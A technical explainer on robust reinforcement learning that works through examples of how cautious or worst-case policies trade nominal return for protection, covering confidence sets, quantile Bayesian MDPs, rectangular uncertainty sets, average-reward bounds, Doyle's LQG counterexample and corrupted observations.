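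Entropy bonuses can likewise change the preferred policy when the agent makes several decisions in a row. Suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms. One room offers a single action worth 9, and the other offers three actions worth 8 each. With the bonus included, the first room is worth 9 and the second $8+\alpha\log3$, which is 9.10 at $\alpha=1$. The agent prefers the second room, and still chooses it when allowed to always take its preferred action. It gives up 1 in nominal return and gains two spare actions in case one of the three stops working. If training continues with a lower coefficient, the agent prefers the first room once $\alpha$ falls below 0.91.

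## Caution while data are scarce

An agent may also keep to the safe option because it has too little data on the risky one. A few lucky trials can make an option look better than it is, so a careful agent judges each option by a low estimate of its value. Mathematically, this agent closely resembles one that prepares for a changed environment, because both maximise the worst-case return over an uncertainty set of transition probabilities around an estimate. They differ in whether the set shrinks as data arrive, which determines whether the return lost to robustness is temporary.

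### Confidence sets and fixed tolerances

A confidence set contains the transition probabilities compatible with the data so far. It typically narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations, and in the limit only the true probabilities remain. A fixed tolerance contains the changes that the designer wants the policy to withstand later, such as extra friction on a robot's joints. The designer chooses its width. Panaganti and Kalathil, for example, estimate the centre of their uncertainty set from samples but treat its radius as a given parameter, so more samples improve the estimate of the centre but don't change the radius.

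The example with the safe option worth 8 and the risky option worth 9 shows the difference. Suppose that the agent has tried the risky option $n$ times and that 90% of the trials succeeded. If it uses the normal approximation and a 95% one-sided lower bound on the success rate, it values the risky option at

$$10\left(0.9-1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{n}}\right)=9-\frac{4.935}{\sqrt n}$$

The bound is 7.44 after 10 trials, just under 8 after 24 and 8.01 after 25. The agent therefore keeps the safe option until it has about 25 trials and then switches. As long as the observed rate stays near 0.9, it never switches back, because the bound keeps rising towards 9. By being cautious, the agent gives up 1 per decision before the switch and nothing afterwards.

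Now suppose the designer also wants protection against a later fall of up to $d$ in the success probability. The agent's estimate becomes $9-10d-4.935/\sqrt n$. With $d=0.15$ it never exceeds 7.5, so the agent keeps the safe option forever and the loss of 1 is permanent. With $d=0.05$ the agent still switches eventually, but only after 98 trials, so its temporary caution lasts about four times as long as it would without this added protection.

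The calculation takes the trials as given. An agent that always picks the option with the higher lower bound would never try the risky one, so the data must come from a simulator, old records or exploratory actions.

### Quantiles of a posterior distribution

The normal approximation is also unreliable for small samples. After three successes in a row, the observed rate is 1 and the estimated variance is 0, so the lower bound on the risky option's value is 10. A Bayesian calculation avoids this by starting from a prior distribution over the transition probabilities and updating it with each observation to give a posterior distribution. With a uniform prior, three straight successes put the 5% quantile of the success probability at 0.47, which makes the risky option worth only 4.7. At a 90% success rate, an agent using this quantile is more cautious than the previous one. It does not switch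 after 36 successes in 40 trials, but it does after 45 in 50.

Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, extend this idea to tasks with many steps. The rewards are known and the transition probabilities are not. For each state and action the agent keeps a Dirichlet posterior, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, whose parameter for each next state is 1 plus the number of times the agent has seen that transition. The Bellman optimality equation then becomes

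$$V(s)=\max_a\left\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho^{\alpha}\!\left[\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\right]\right\}$$

where $\rho^\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the bracketed sum when $P$ follows the posterior. With $\alpha=0.1$, the agent uses a figure that the true expected value exceeds with posterior probability 90%. A low quantile penalises actions that the agent has rarely tried, and a high quantile gives them a bonus.

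A guarantee for the whole task needs a much lower quantile at each step. In a problem with 16 states, using the 0.66% quantile ($1-0.9^{1/16}$) gives 90% confidence that a policy's true value is at least the computed value in every state. Maximising a quantile of the whole return directly would be less conservative, but it is computationally intractable in general.

The main theorem concerns how far the quantile distorts the value of a fixed policy $\pi$. If the agent has visited state $s$ a large number of times $n_s$, the average one-step shift is approximately

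$$z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]}{n_s}}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution: −1.645 for $\alpha=0.05$ and 0 for $\alpha=0.5$. In the two-option example the variance is 9, so the formula gives $-4.935/\sqrt n$, the same correction as before. Over many steps the shifts add up to at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest of them. The distortion therefore shrinks as one over the square root of the number of data points, and four times as much data halves it.

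The theorem assumes that the agent follows $\pi$ throughout and that each state keeps receiving a fixed share of the visits. It does not apply to actions that the agent avoids.

### When caution keeps the data away

Song and colleagues construct two small problems that support opposite conclusions. In both, let the discount factor be 0.9 and let a safe action give a reward of 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 5. The agent is 90% sure that the alternative is good.

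In one problem, the alternative to the safe action is irreversible and yields a reward of 1 per step forever if it is good, or −1 if it is bad. Averaging over its posterior, one agent values the alternative at 7.2 and takes it. With probability 10%, it then earns −9 instead of the 5 it would have earned from the safe action, and it cannot reverse the choice whatever it learns later. An agent with $\alpha=0.1$ stays with the safe action.

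In the other problem, a single trial shows whether the alternative is good, and the agent can still go back to earning 0.5 per step. The trial lowers the return from 5 to 4.5 if the alternative is bad and raises it to 8.1 if it is good. The agent with $\alpha=0.1$ never makes the trial, because it uses the current posterior to compute the values of the states after the trial in its Bellman equation, ignoring what it would have learned. The safe action provides no new information, so the posterior never changes and the agent stays cautious forever.

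Under a confidence set, the price of robustness disappears only if the agent keeps collecting data on the actions that it would rather avoid.

For this reason the researchers vary the quantile during training. The agent recomputes its policy at random moments, after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. At the $k$-th update it uses

$$\alpha_k(s,a)=\max\left\{1-\delta\,\frac{N_k(s,a)}{\bar N_k}\,\frac{\ln(2k)}{\sqrt k},\ \underline\alpha\right\}$$

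where $N_k(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$ (counted as at least 1), $\bar N_k$ is the average of these counts, $\delta$ sets the strength of the early caution, and $\underline\alpha$ is a floor. Early on, nearly every quantile sits at the floor. Later the quantiles for neglected actions rise and turn the penalty into a bonus.

In one experiment, the floor was 0.2, $\delta$ was 10, and a run had 4,500 steps and thus about 900 updates. By the end, an action with an average number of visits still had a quantile of 0.2, while one with a tenth as many visits had reached 0.75. Caution about familiar actions matters little by then, because their posteriors are narrow.

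With $S$ states, $A$ actions and at least $S^2A$ steps, the total regret after $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\gamma\sqrt{SAT\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{1-\underline\alpha}\right)}+\delta SA\sqrt T+\frac{SA}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

up to logarithmic factors. The regret at a step is the optimal value of the current state minus the value of the policy in use, and the bound is an average over the prior, so it does not promise anything about one particular environment. Because the total grows like $\sqrt T$, the average per step falls to zero. The middle term is the bound's allowance for early caution, and it vanishes per step at the same rate as the rest. A second bound, also of order $\sqrt T$, compares the agent with the best policy for the cautious quantile $\underline\alpha$.

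### What the experiments found

The experiments compared the schedule with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and with posterior sampling, which draws one set of transition probabilities from the posterior and acts optimally for it. Each curve averages 100 runs.

RiverSwim is a chain of states with a small reward of 0.005 at the near end and a much larger one at the far end. With 6 states, the agent with a fixed quantile of 0.1 stayed near the start and earned about 0.005 per step, while the one with 0.5 reached the far end more often. With 10 states, the agent stayed near the start at all three fixed quantiles, and regret grew roughly linearly. Because this happened even at 0.5, which is approximately neutral, pessimism cannot be the whole explanation. The agent also needs an incentive to explore, which the schedule provides. The schedule had lower regret than posterior sampling on both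 chains.

The other test was a slippery 4-by-4 grid with a shortcut that drops the agent into a hole 70% or 90% of the time. In the hole, each attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.2. Caution helped here even by the ordinary standard of return in the true environment, since the schedule and the fixed quantiles all had lower regret than posterior sampling. Among the fixed quantiles, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 could do worse than 0.3.

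On the same grid without the shortcut, total regret was 297 for $\delta=5$, 291 for $\delta=10$ and 288 for $\delta=15$. More early caution slightly reduced regret, although the theoretical upper bound on regret rises with $\delta$. Keeping the bound's caution term at the same order as its first term would require $\delta$ to be about 0.125 on this grid, far below the values used. The comparison left out algorithms with explicit exploration bonuses, so it does not show that the schedule is the best way to escape the trap.

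### The price in samples and the price in return

A separate question is whether, for a fixed tolerance, finding a robust-optimal policy takes more data than finding an optimal one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) answer it in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* for a simulator that supplies the same number of samples for every state and action, so the agent's choices cannot leave any of them short of data. They count the samples needed to find a policy whose worst-case return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible worst-case return from every starting state. The adversary may change the transition probabilities for each state and action separately, up to a distance $\sigma$.

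They study two distances. The total variation distance between $P$ and $P'$ is $\frac12\sum|P'-P|$, the amount of probability that moves from some outcomes to others. The chi-square divergence is $\sum(P'-P)^2/P$, so the same change in probability adds more to the divergence for a rare outcome than for a likely one. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Learning problem | Samples needed | Relative to ordinary learning at $\gamma=0.99$ |
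|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $SA/\left[(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2\right]$ | 1 |
| Total variation, $\sigma$ up to about $1-\gamma$ | $SA/\left[(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2\right]$ | 1 |
| Total variation, larger $\sigma$ | $SA/\left[(1-\gamma)^2\sigma\varepsilon^2\right]$ | 0.1 for $\sigma=0.1$ |
| Chi-square, $\sigma$ near 1 | $SA/\left[(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\right]$ | 100 |

Under total variation, the robust problem is never harder than the ordinary one, and it becomes easier as the tolerance grows. This is because the adversary can send the agent from any state to the worst state with probability $\sigma$ at every step, which brings the values of all states closer together. At $\gamma=0.99$, the values of two states can differ by up to 100 in the ordinary problem, but with $\sigma=0.1$ they can differ by at most $1/(1-0.99\times0.9)$, or about 9. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities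 therefore matter less.

Chi-square sets can make the problem harder because they amplify rare events. With $\sigma=1$, the adversary can raise an outcome's probability from $q$ to $q+\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. This can raise an accident's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, but an accident with probability zero stays impossible. The agent therefore has to distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero, which takes on the order of 10,000 samples. Under total variation with $\sigma=0.1$, both accidents have a worst-case probability of about 0.1, so the distinction hardly matters.

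The chi-square results leave a wide range of $\sigma$ unresolved. Ignoring constants, at $\gamma=0.99$ they prove that the robust problem needs at least as many samples as the ordinary one when $\sigma$ is up to about 5 or above about a million. Between those values, the lower bound for the robust problem is below the ordinary requirement and the upper bound is above it, so it is unknown which problem needs more samples.

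The number of samples proven sufficient may also be large because the proof is loose. For total variation, the earlier guarantee by Panaganti and Kalathil required about 100,000 times as many samples as ordinary learning in a problem with 1,000 states at $\gamma=0.99$, and Shi and colleagues showed that none of this excess was necessary. The earlier guarantee for a third distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, contains a factor that grows exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$, but it too is only an upper limit on the number of samples the algorithm needs.

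None of these rates includes the nominal return lost by optimizing for the worst case. Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance from the best nominal return in the ordinary problem and from the best worst-case return in the robust problem. Both distances go to zero with unlimited samples, but the two policies can still have different nominal returns.

As the tolerance for change grows, a cautious agent can need fewer samples but give up more return. In the two-option example, suppose the agent must allow for the success probability falling by more than 0.2. Even an option that now always succeeds would then be worth less than 8 in the worst case, so the agent can choose the safe option without any trials, but it gives up 1 in nominal return forever. With a tolerance of 0.05, the agent needs 98 trials and eventually gives up no nominal return.

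## Environments that differ from the training model

More data shrinks a confidence set but not a tolerance that the designer has fixed in advance, such as an allowance for a heavier load on a robot. To measure how much such a tolerance reduces performance, we can consider a designer who knows the training model exactly and solves both the ordinary and the robust problem to optimality. Any gap that remains between the two solutions is then a property of the problem and is not caused by learning.

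### The robust Bellman equation

An exact method for the robust problem exists when the uncertainty set has a structure known as rectangularity. Let $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ be the set of next-state probabilities that the adversary may use after action $a$ in state $s$. The uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if the adversary can choose from each $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ separately, so that its choice for one state and action places no limit on its choices elsewhere. The best worst-case values then satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

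$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal U_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

The only difference from the ordinary equation is the minimum over $p$. If every $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ contains only the training model's probabilities, the two equations are the same.

Under a weaker condition, $s$-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses separately for each state but must choose for all the actions in a state together. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) explains that the adversary then knows the agent's action probabilities but not which action the agent will draw, and the agent may do better by randomising.

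A three-state problem from Grand-Clément illustrates this. From the start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise, and action 2 has the two probabilities swapped. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. The adversary may set $p$ anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent always takes the same action, the adversary can send it to the bad state every time. If the agent instead picks each action with probability 1/2, it reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, which guarantees a return of 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. With an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the adversary could make both actions lead to the bad state, so no policy could guarantee more than 0.

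The robust equation has a unique solution for the same reason as the ordinary one. Take two guesses $V$ and $W$ that differ by at most $D$ in any state. For any fixed $p$, the average next value under $V$ exceeds the average under $W$ by at most $D$. Now let $p$ be the adversary's best choice against $W$. The same $p$ holds $V$ to at most $D$ more, so the minimum for $V$ is at most $D$ above the minimum for $W$. The argument also works with $V$ and $W$ exchanged, and taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the difference. After discounting,

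$$\max_s|TV(s)-TW(s)|\le\gamma\,\max_s|V(s)-W(s)|$$

where $T$ stands for the right-hand side of the robust equation. If $V$ and $W$ both solve the equation, applying $T$ changes neither of them, so $D\le\gamma D$ and $D$ must be zero. The same inequality makes robust value iteration converge, just as ordinary value iteration does.

The argument so far does not use rectangularity, which is needed to show that the solution is the best worst-case return. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) proves that, for $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, the adversary's separate choices against a given policy combine into one permitted environment, where the policy's ordinary return is its worst-case return. Without rectangularity, there may be no permitted environment that combines the most harmful choices for different states. The equation then describes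 an adversary with more freedom than the designer intended, and its solution is only a lower bound on the best worst-case return. Finding a robust-optimal policy for general uncertainty sets is NP-hard, as Abate and colleagues note, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

### The frontier for two options

In the example with the safe and the risky option, suppose that the risky option succeeds with probability 0.9 in the training environment and that this probability may fall by up to 0.2 after training.

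| Policy | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Risky option | 9 | 7 |
| Safe option | 8 | 8 |

The optimal policy takes the risky option and the robust-optimal policy takes the safe one. The robust-optimal policy's return is $9-8=1$ lower than the optimal policy's in the training model and $8-7=1$ higher in the worst case. All four returns are exact, so further training cannot change them.

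An agent can also mix the options. If it takes the risky one with probability $x$, its nominal return is $8+x$ and its worst-case return is $8-x$. The frontier is therefore a straight line, along which every gain in one return costs the same amount of the other. With weight $\lambda$ on nominal return, Xu and Mannor's weighted sum is

$$\lambda(8+x)+(1-\lambda)(8-x)=8+(2\lambda-1)x$$

The best choice is $x=1$ when $\lambda$ is above one half and $x=0$ when it is below. At exactly one half, every mixture is equally good. In this example, we can also read $1-\lambda$ as the probability that the fall of 0.2 will happen. The risky option is worth taking if the designer thinks this probability is below one half.

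The result depends on how large a fall the designer wants to allow for:

| Largest fall in success probability | Worst-case return of the risky option | Price of robustness | Cost of fragility | Weight at which the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.15 | 7.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.89 |

For a fall of up to 0.1 there is no trade-off, because the risky option is at least as good as the safe one even in the worst case. For any larger fall, the robust-optimal policy gives up 1 unit of nominal return. Its worst-case advantage over the nominally optimal policy grows steadily from zero, so just above the threshold it offers almost no extra protection. A designer who is unsure about the tolerance might therefore want to look at the whole frontier before choosing a policy.

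Tasks with many steps are harder. Xu and Mannor show that when both the rewards and the transition probabilities are uncertain, the best compromise may depend on the agent's entire history, which makes it intractable in general. Reading $1-\lambda$ as a probability suggests why the history matters. An agent that may be in either the training environment or a worse one can learn something about which one it is in from the transitions it has seen, and a policy that depends only on the current state does not use this information.

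The two gaps also obey a simple identity, which follows from rearranging their definitions:

$$\text{price}+\text{cost of fragility}=\left[J_0(\pi_{\text{opt}})-J_{\mathcal U}(\pi_{\text{opt}})\right]-\left[J_0(\pi_{\text{rob}})-J_{\mathcal U}(\pi_{\text{rob}})\right]$$

Each bracket is the amount one policy loses when the adversary acts. In the two-option example, the optimal policy loses 2 and the robust-optimal policy loses nothing, so the gaps sum to 2. In Petrik's pest-control problem, the losses are $16,781 and $7,152, so the gaps sum to their difference, $9,629. Since no policy gains from the adversary, the gaps can never sum to more than the optimal policy's loss.

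### How large the gaps can become

A change that hardly matters in one step can have a large effect if it applies to every step. Li and colleagues give an example with a single decision at the start. Going right gives an immediate reward of 1. Going left leads along a chain of states where the only reward comes at the end and is worth 1.01 after discounting. In the training environment the agent never leaves the chain early, so going left is optimal. In a slightly different environment, each move along the chain fails with probability 0.01, and the agent then gets nothing. If 99 moves carry this risk, going left is worth only $1.01\times0.99^{99}$, or 0.37. An agent that goes right therefore gets 0.01 less than one that goes left in the training environment, but 0.63 more in the changed one. Li and colleagues attribute the fragility of going left to the sparse reward, a common feature of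 practical tasks, since the agent has to complete the whole chain to receive any reward.

In this case the designer should clearly choose the robust policy. The choice is less obvious in the gambler's problem, one of Panaganti and Kalathil's two test tasks. A gambler chooses how many dollars to stake on each coin flip until she has either $100 or nothing. Panaganti and Kalathil used a coin that lands heads 60% of the time as the training model. When they lowered this probability, the ordinary policy's success rate dropped sharply, while the robust policy did consistently better.

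Suppose a gambler starts with $50 and wants only to maximise her chance of reaching $100, with no discounting. If the coin is favourable, the best policy is to stake $1 at a time, because her advantage accumulates over many small bets. With an unfavourable coin, her disadvantage would accumulate in the same way, so the best policy is to stake everything at once.

| Probability of heads | Success rate with $1 stakes | Success rate with one $50 stake |
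|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | almost 100% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.49 | 12% | 49% |
| 0.45 | 0.004% | 45% |

If the probability of heads can be anything from 0.45 to 0.60, the robust-optimal policy is the single large bet. The price of robustness is 40 percentage points and the cost of fragility is 45, so each policy does very poorly by the standard the other optimizes. If the probability never falls below 0.50, the small bets are best by both standards, so there is no trade-off.

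For rewards between 0 and 1, these gaps can be at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Panaganti and Kalathil use a two-state example to prove that the loss from using a non-robust policy can grow at this rate. In the training environment, the agent takes a penalty of $100\gamma/99$ to move from state 0 to state 1, where it then earns 1 per step forever. In the other environment, it falls back to state 0 after each reward and has to take the penalty again to return. The penalty is slightly larger than the discounted reward, so an agent that keeps returning to state 1 slowly loses reward overall. The robust-optimal policy never moves to state 1 and earns 0.

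At $\gamma=0.99$, the optimal policy's worst-case return is −0.50, so the cost of fragility is only 0.50, although the largest possible return is close to 100. The theorem describes growth as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and its constant is small. The price of robustness is much larger in this example, because choosing the robust-optimal policy means losing the optimal policy's entire nominal return of 98 to avoid a possible loss of 0.50.

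Either gap can come close to its limit, even in a simple example where an agent chooses once between two states and stays there forever. The safe state always gives a reward of 0.99 per step. The risky state gives 1 per step in the training environment, but the adversary can replace it with a state that gives 0. At $\gamma=0.99$, with rewards starting one step after the choice, choosing the safe state loses 0.99 of return in the training environment, while choosing the risky state loses 98 in the worst case. If the safe state gives 0.01 per step instead, the two losses are swapped. The discount factor therefore limits the size of the gaps but doesn't determine which is larger.

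### Bounds for the average reward

Some tasks, such as running a machine for years, have no natural end and no reason to discount future rewards. For these tasks, researchers often use the long-run average reward per step, which has no discount factor $\gamma$, so the limit $1/(1-\gamma)$ is undefined. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) proves a bound for this case that depends on the structure of the task.

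The bound has two ingredients. The first, $\sigma$, is again the adversary's limit in total variation distance. The second, $H_0$, measures how much it matters in the training environment where the agent is. It comes from the Bellman equation for average reward,

$$\rho^*+h(s)=\max_a\left\{r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\right\}$$

where $\rho^*$ is the best average reward and $h(s)$, the bias, is the head start that an agent gets by beginning in state $s$. The difference between the highest and the lowest bias is the span, and $H_0$ is the smallest span of any solution, or 1 if that is larger.

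Yang and colleagues show that some optimal policy has a worst-case average reward of at least $\rho^*-\sigma H_0$. If the agent follows a policy that attains the maximum in the equation above, the adversary can lower the expected bias of the next state by at most $\sigma H_0$ by moving probability $\sigma$ from the best next states to the worst. The agent therefore loses at most $\sigma H_0$ per step, and so at most $\sigma H_0$ in average reward. The identity for the two gaps then implies that the price of robustness and the cost of fragility sum to at most $\sigma H_0$.

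A small example reaches this bound exactly. A working machine earns 1 per step in fast mode and 0.95 in slow mode, and a broken machine earns nothing. Each step of repair succeeds with probability 0.1, so a breakdown lasts ten steps and loses ten units of reward on average, so $H_0=10$. The machine never breaks down in the training environment. After deployment, the adversary can move 0.01 of probability per step in fast mode and during repairs, but not in slow mode. A machine in fast mode then breaks down with probability 0.01 per step, and each step of repair succeeds with probability 0.09, so the machine works 90% of the time.

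Fast mode therefore has a nominal average of 1 and a worst-case average of 0.90, while slow mode earns 0.95 in both cases. Slow mode earns 0.05 less than fast mode in the nominal case and 0.05 more in the worst case, and these two differences add up to $\sigma H_0=0.1$. If repairs took only two steps on average, $H_0$ would be 2 and fast mode could lose at most 0.02, so it would also be best in the worst case.

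A designer can also use the bound to tell when robust planning is unnecessary. If $\sigma H_0$ is well below the loss the designer will accept, a suitable optimal policy is already robust enough. Yang and colleagues built an algorithm that uses the data to choose between ordinary and robust planning without being given $H_0$. In their simulations, it chose ordinary planning when $\sigma H_0$ was 0.2 times the acceptable loss and robust planning when it was twice the acceptable loss. The worst-case performance of the ordinary policies worsened as the uncertainty grew, but the policies the algorithm selected stayed within the acceptable loss.

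All of this assumes that, for every policy and every permitted environment, the agent can end up for good in only one group of states. This assumption fails for the machine if nobody can repair a breakdown. In the training environment, a working machine in fast mode still earns 1 per step forever. If the breakdown probability increases at all, even to one in a million, the machine eventually breaks, its long-run average is 0, and the cost of fragility is 0.95. The long-run average also doesn't show how long the machine lasts before it breaks, so a designer who cares about the next ten years may prefer a discounted return.

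Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, develop a planning method for tasks in which the best average reward can depend on the starting state. They replace the single Bellman equation with two. The first compares the long-run average rewards that the available choices lead to, and the second compares rewards and biases among choices that tie on the average. If the equations have a finite solution, every policy the algorithm outputs after some finite number of steps is exactly robust-optimal. A finite solution always exists when total variation distance limits the adversary.

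The paper compares this algorithm with an ordinary planner that uses the same kind of updates but ignores the adversary. The three test models have three to six states, and Wang and Atia know the exact worst-case value of every policy in them. One model has leakage between groups of states, another has periodic cycles, and the last has a choice between a safe and a risky option. The robust planner found policies with the best possible worst-case average in all three. The ordinary planner also converged for its training model, but its policies had strictly lower worst-case averages. Both planners had converged and neither learned from samples, so the difference between their objectives must have caused this gap. The experiments show that the gap can remain after convergence, but the models are too small to indicate how often it does in larger tasks.

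### When the price is avoidable

A robust planner can give up nominal return without gaining any protection. This can happen when several policies share the best worst-case return, because a standard robust planner ranks them equally and may choose one with a lower nominal return.

Abate and colleagues show the problem with a two-state example. The starting state gives no reward, and the other state gives a reward of 1 per step and leads back to the start half the time. From the start, action 1 reaches the rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and action 2 reaches it with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0, and the agent never leaves the starting state. Every policy then has a return of 0, so every policy is robust-optimal, even though action 2 is better for every other value of $\xi$. If $\xi$ is 0.5 in the training environment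 and $\gamma=0.9$, action 2 has a return of 6.21 and action 1 has a return of 4.50. A robust planner that picks action 1 therefore gets a return 1.71 lower in that environment without improving its worst case.

To exclude such choices, Abate and colleagues say that one policy strictly dominates another if its return is at least as high in every environment of the uncertainty set and higher in at least one. A best-effort policy is one that no other policy strictly dominates. They prove that for $s$-rectangular sets there is always a policy that is both robust-optimal and best-effort, and they give an algorithm that finds one with little more computation than robust value iteration.

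This criterion differs slightly from choosing the robust-optimal policy with the highest nominal return. If two robust-optimal policies are each better in some environments, both may be best-effort even if one has a lower nominal return. A designer who trusts the training model would choose the one with the higher nominal return, while one who expects some moderate disturbance might prefer the other. When there is only one robust-optimal policy, as in the two-option example with a fall of 0.2, both rules select it.

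A designer can also sacrifice less performance for robustness by describing the possible changes more accurately. Rectangular sets make the robust problem solvable, but they often include combinations of changes that could never occur together. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on how the drone flies, but a rectangular set lets the adversary choose a different wind for each of the drone's states and manoeuvres.

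The effect on the price of robustness can be large. Suppose the agent chooses between the safe and the risky option three times in a row, with a different machine each time, and wear lowers a machine's success probability by 0.2. A rectangular set allows all three machines to be worn at once. Always taking the risky option then has a worst-case return of 21, while always taking the safe option returns 24, so the price is $27-24=3$. If the designer knows that at most one machine is worn, always taking the risky option has a worst-case return of $9+9+7=25$. This policy then has both the highest nominal return and the highest worst-case return, so the price is zero. Grand-Clément lists uncertainty sets of this type under the name "lightning does not strike twice".

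Goyal and Grand-Clément's healthcare example follows the same pattern: robustness no longer reduced nominal performance once a few common factors drove all the deviations. Non-rectangular robust problems are generally hard to solve, but those with uncertainty sets built from common factors stay tractable if the adversary can choose each factor separately.

A smaller uncertainty set is an improvement only if it still contains the changes that will occur. If two of the three machines turn out to be worn, the risky policy earns 23, less than the 24 the safe policy would have earned.

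### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

Control engineers met the same problem in the 1970s with controllers they could compute exactly. In linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a system's state changes according to linear equations with Gaussian noise, and the controller receives noisy measurements and aims to minimise an average quadratic cost. The optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from the measurements, then multiplies the estimate by fixed gains. John Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) showed that there is no level of model error, however small, that every such controller is certain to tolerate.

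His counterexample has two state variables, a control $u$ and a measurement $y$:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v$$

Here $w$ and $v$ are independent white noise, with intensity $\nu$ for $w$ and 1 for $v$. The measurement noise is part of the training model, so it does not count as a disturbance. The cost per unit of time is the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$. The optimal feedback rule is $u=-f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2)$, where $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ are the filter's estimates. The filter corrects both estimates by $d$ times the difference between the measured and the expected $y$. The two gains are

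$$f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\nu}$$

With both weights at 60, that is $q=\nu=60$, both gains are 10.

Now suppose that the actuator applies $m$ times the commanded control, while the controller still assumes that $m=1$. The system and the filter together have the characteristic polynomial

$$s^4+16s^3+66s^2+\left[16+200(m-1)\right]s+\left[1-100(m-1)\right]$$

The loop is stable only if every root has a negative real part, which requires every coefficient to be positive. The last coefficient reaches zero at $m=1.01$, so an actuator that is 1% too strong is enough to destabilise the optimal controller. The Routh–Hurwitz test, which determines stability from the coefficients, shows that the loop also becomes unstable once the actuator is about 7% too weak.

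For general weights, the upper limit is $1+1/(fd)$. Both gains grow with their weights, so large weights can make the margin arbitrarily small. With both weights at 10,000, it is about 0.01%. Outside the stable range, the state and the cost grow without bound. If the uncertainty set includes an actuator error of 2%, the optimal controller's worst-case cost and cost of fragility are therefore both infinite. Solving the design equations more precisely does not help, because the formulas for $f$ and $d$ are already exact.

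The result surprised engineers because the same type of controller is very robust when it can measure the whole state without noise. In Doyle's system, the optimal rule is then $u=-f(x_1+x_2)$ with the same gain of 10, and the characteristic polynomial is

$$s^2+(10m-2)s+1$$

This loop is stable for every $m$ above 0.2, so the actuator could lose almost 80% of its strength or become arbitrarily strong without destabilizing the loop. Control theorists had already proved that optimal full-state controllers with one control input are guaranteed to tolerate any gain above half the assumed value or, alternatively, a phase error of up to 60 degrees. Adding an optimal filter to an optimal feedback rule removes this guarantee.

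A different filter can restore some of the margin in Doyle's example, but it raises the average cost in the training model. If the filter corrects $\hat x_2$ by 19 times the measurement difference instead of 10 times, and everything else stays the same, the loop tolerates an actuator that is up to 10% too strong or about 28% too weak. The average cost rises from 8,000 to about 13,570, an increase of 70%. Another controller might achieve the same tolerance with a lower average cost, but that cost would still be above 8,000 because the optimal controller for this problem is unique.

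## Corrupted observations

A disturbance can change what the agent observes without changing the environment. For example, a navigation system may place a car a metre from its true position, or an attacker may alter the pixels of a camera image. In the first case, the agent chooses an action based on the reported position, but the car moves from its true position.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard model of this problem and gave an example in which no single policy is robust-optimal from every state. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proved that under one assumption the optimal policy is also robust-optimal, so robustness requires no loss of performance. Which result is the better guide to a task depends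 on how often a small observation error changes the best action and how much reward the wrong action loses.

### The state-adversarial decision process

For each state $s$, the designer specifies a set $B(s)$ of states that the adversary may show in its place, usually all states within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $s$. In this section, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the observation error, not an exploration rate. An adversary is a fixed rule $\nu$ that picks one state $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$, while the reward and the next state still depend on the true state $s$. The uncertainty set is the set of all such rules, and $\nu(s)=s$ means no disturbance.

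The worst-case values of a fixed policy $\pi$ satisfy

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

The false state $\hat s$ appears only in the policy.

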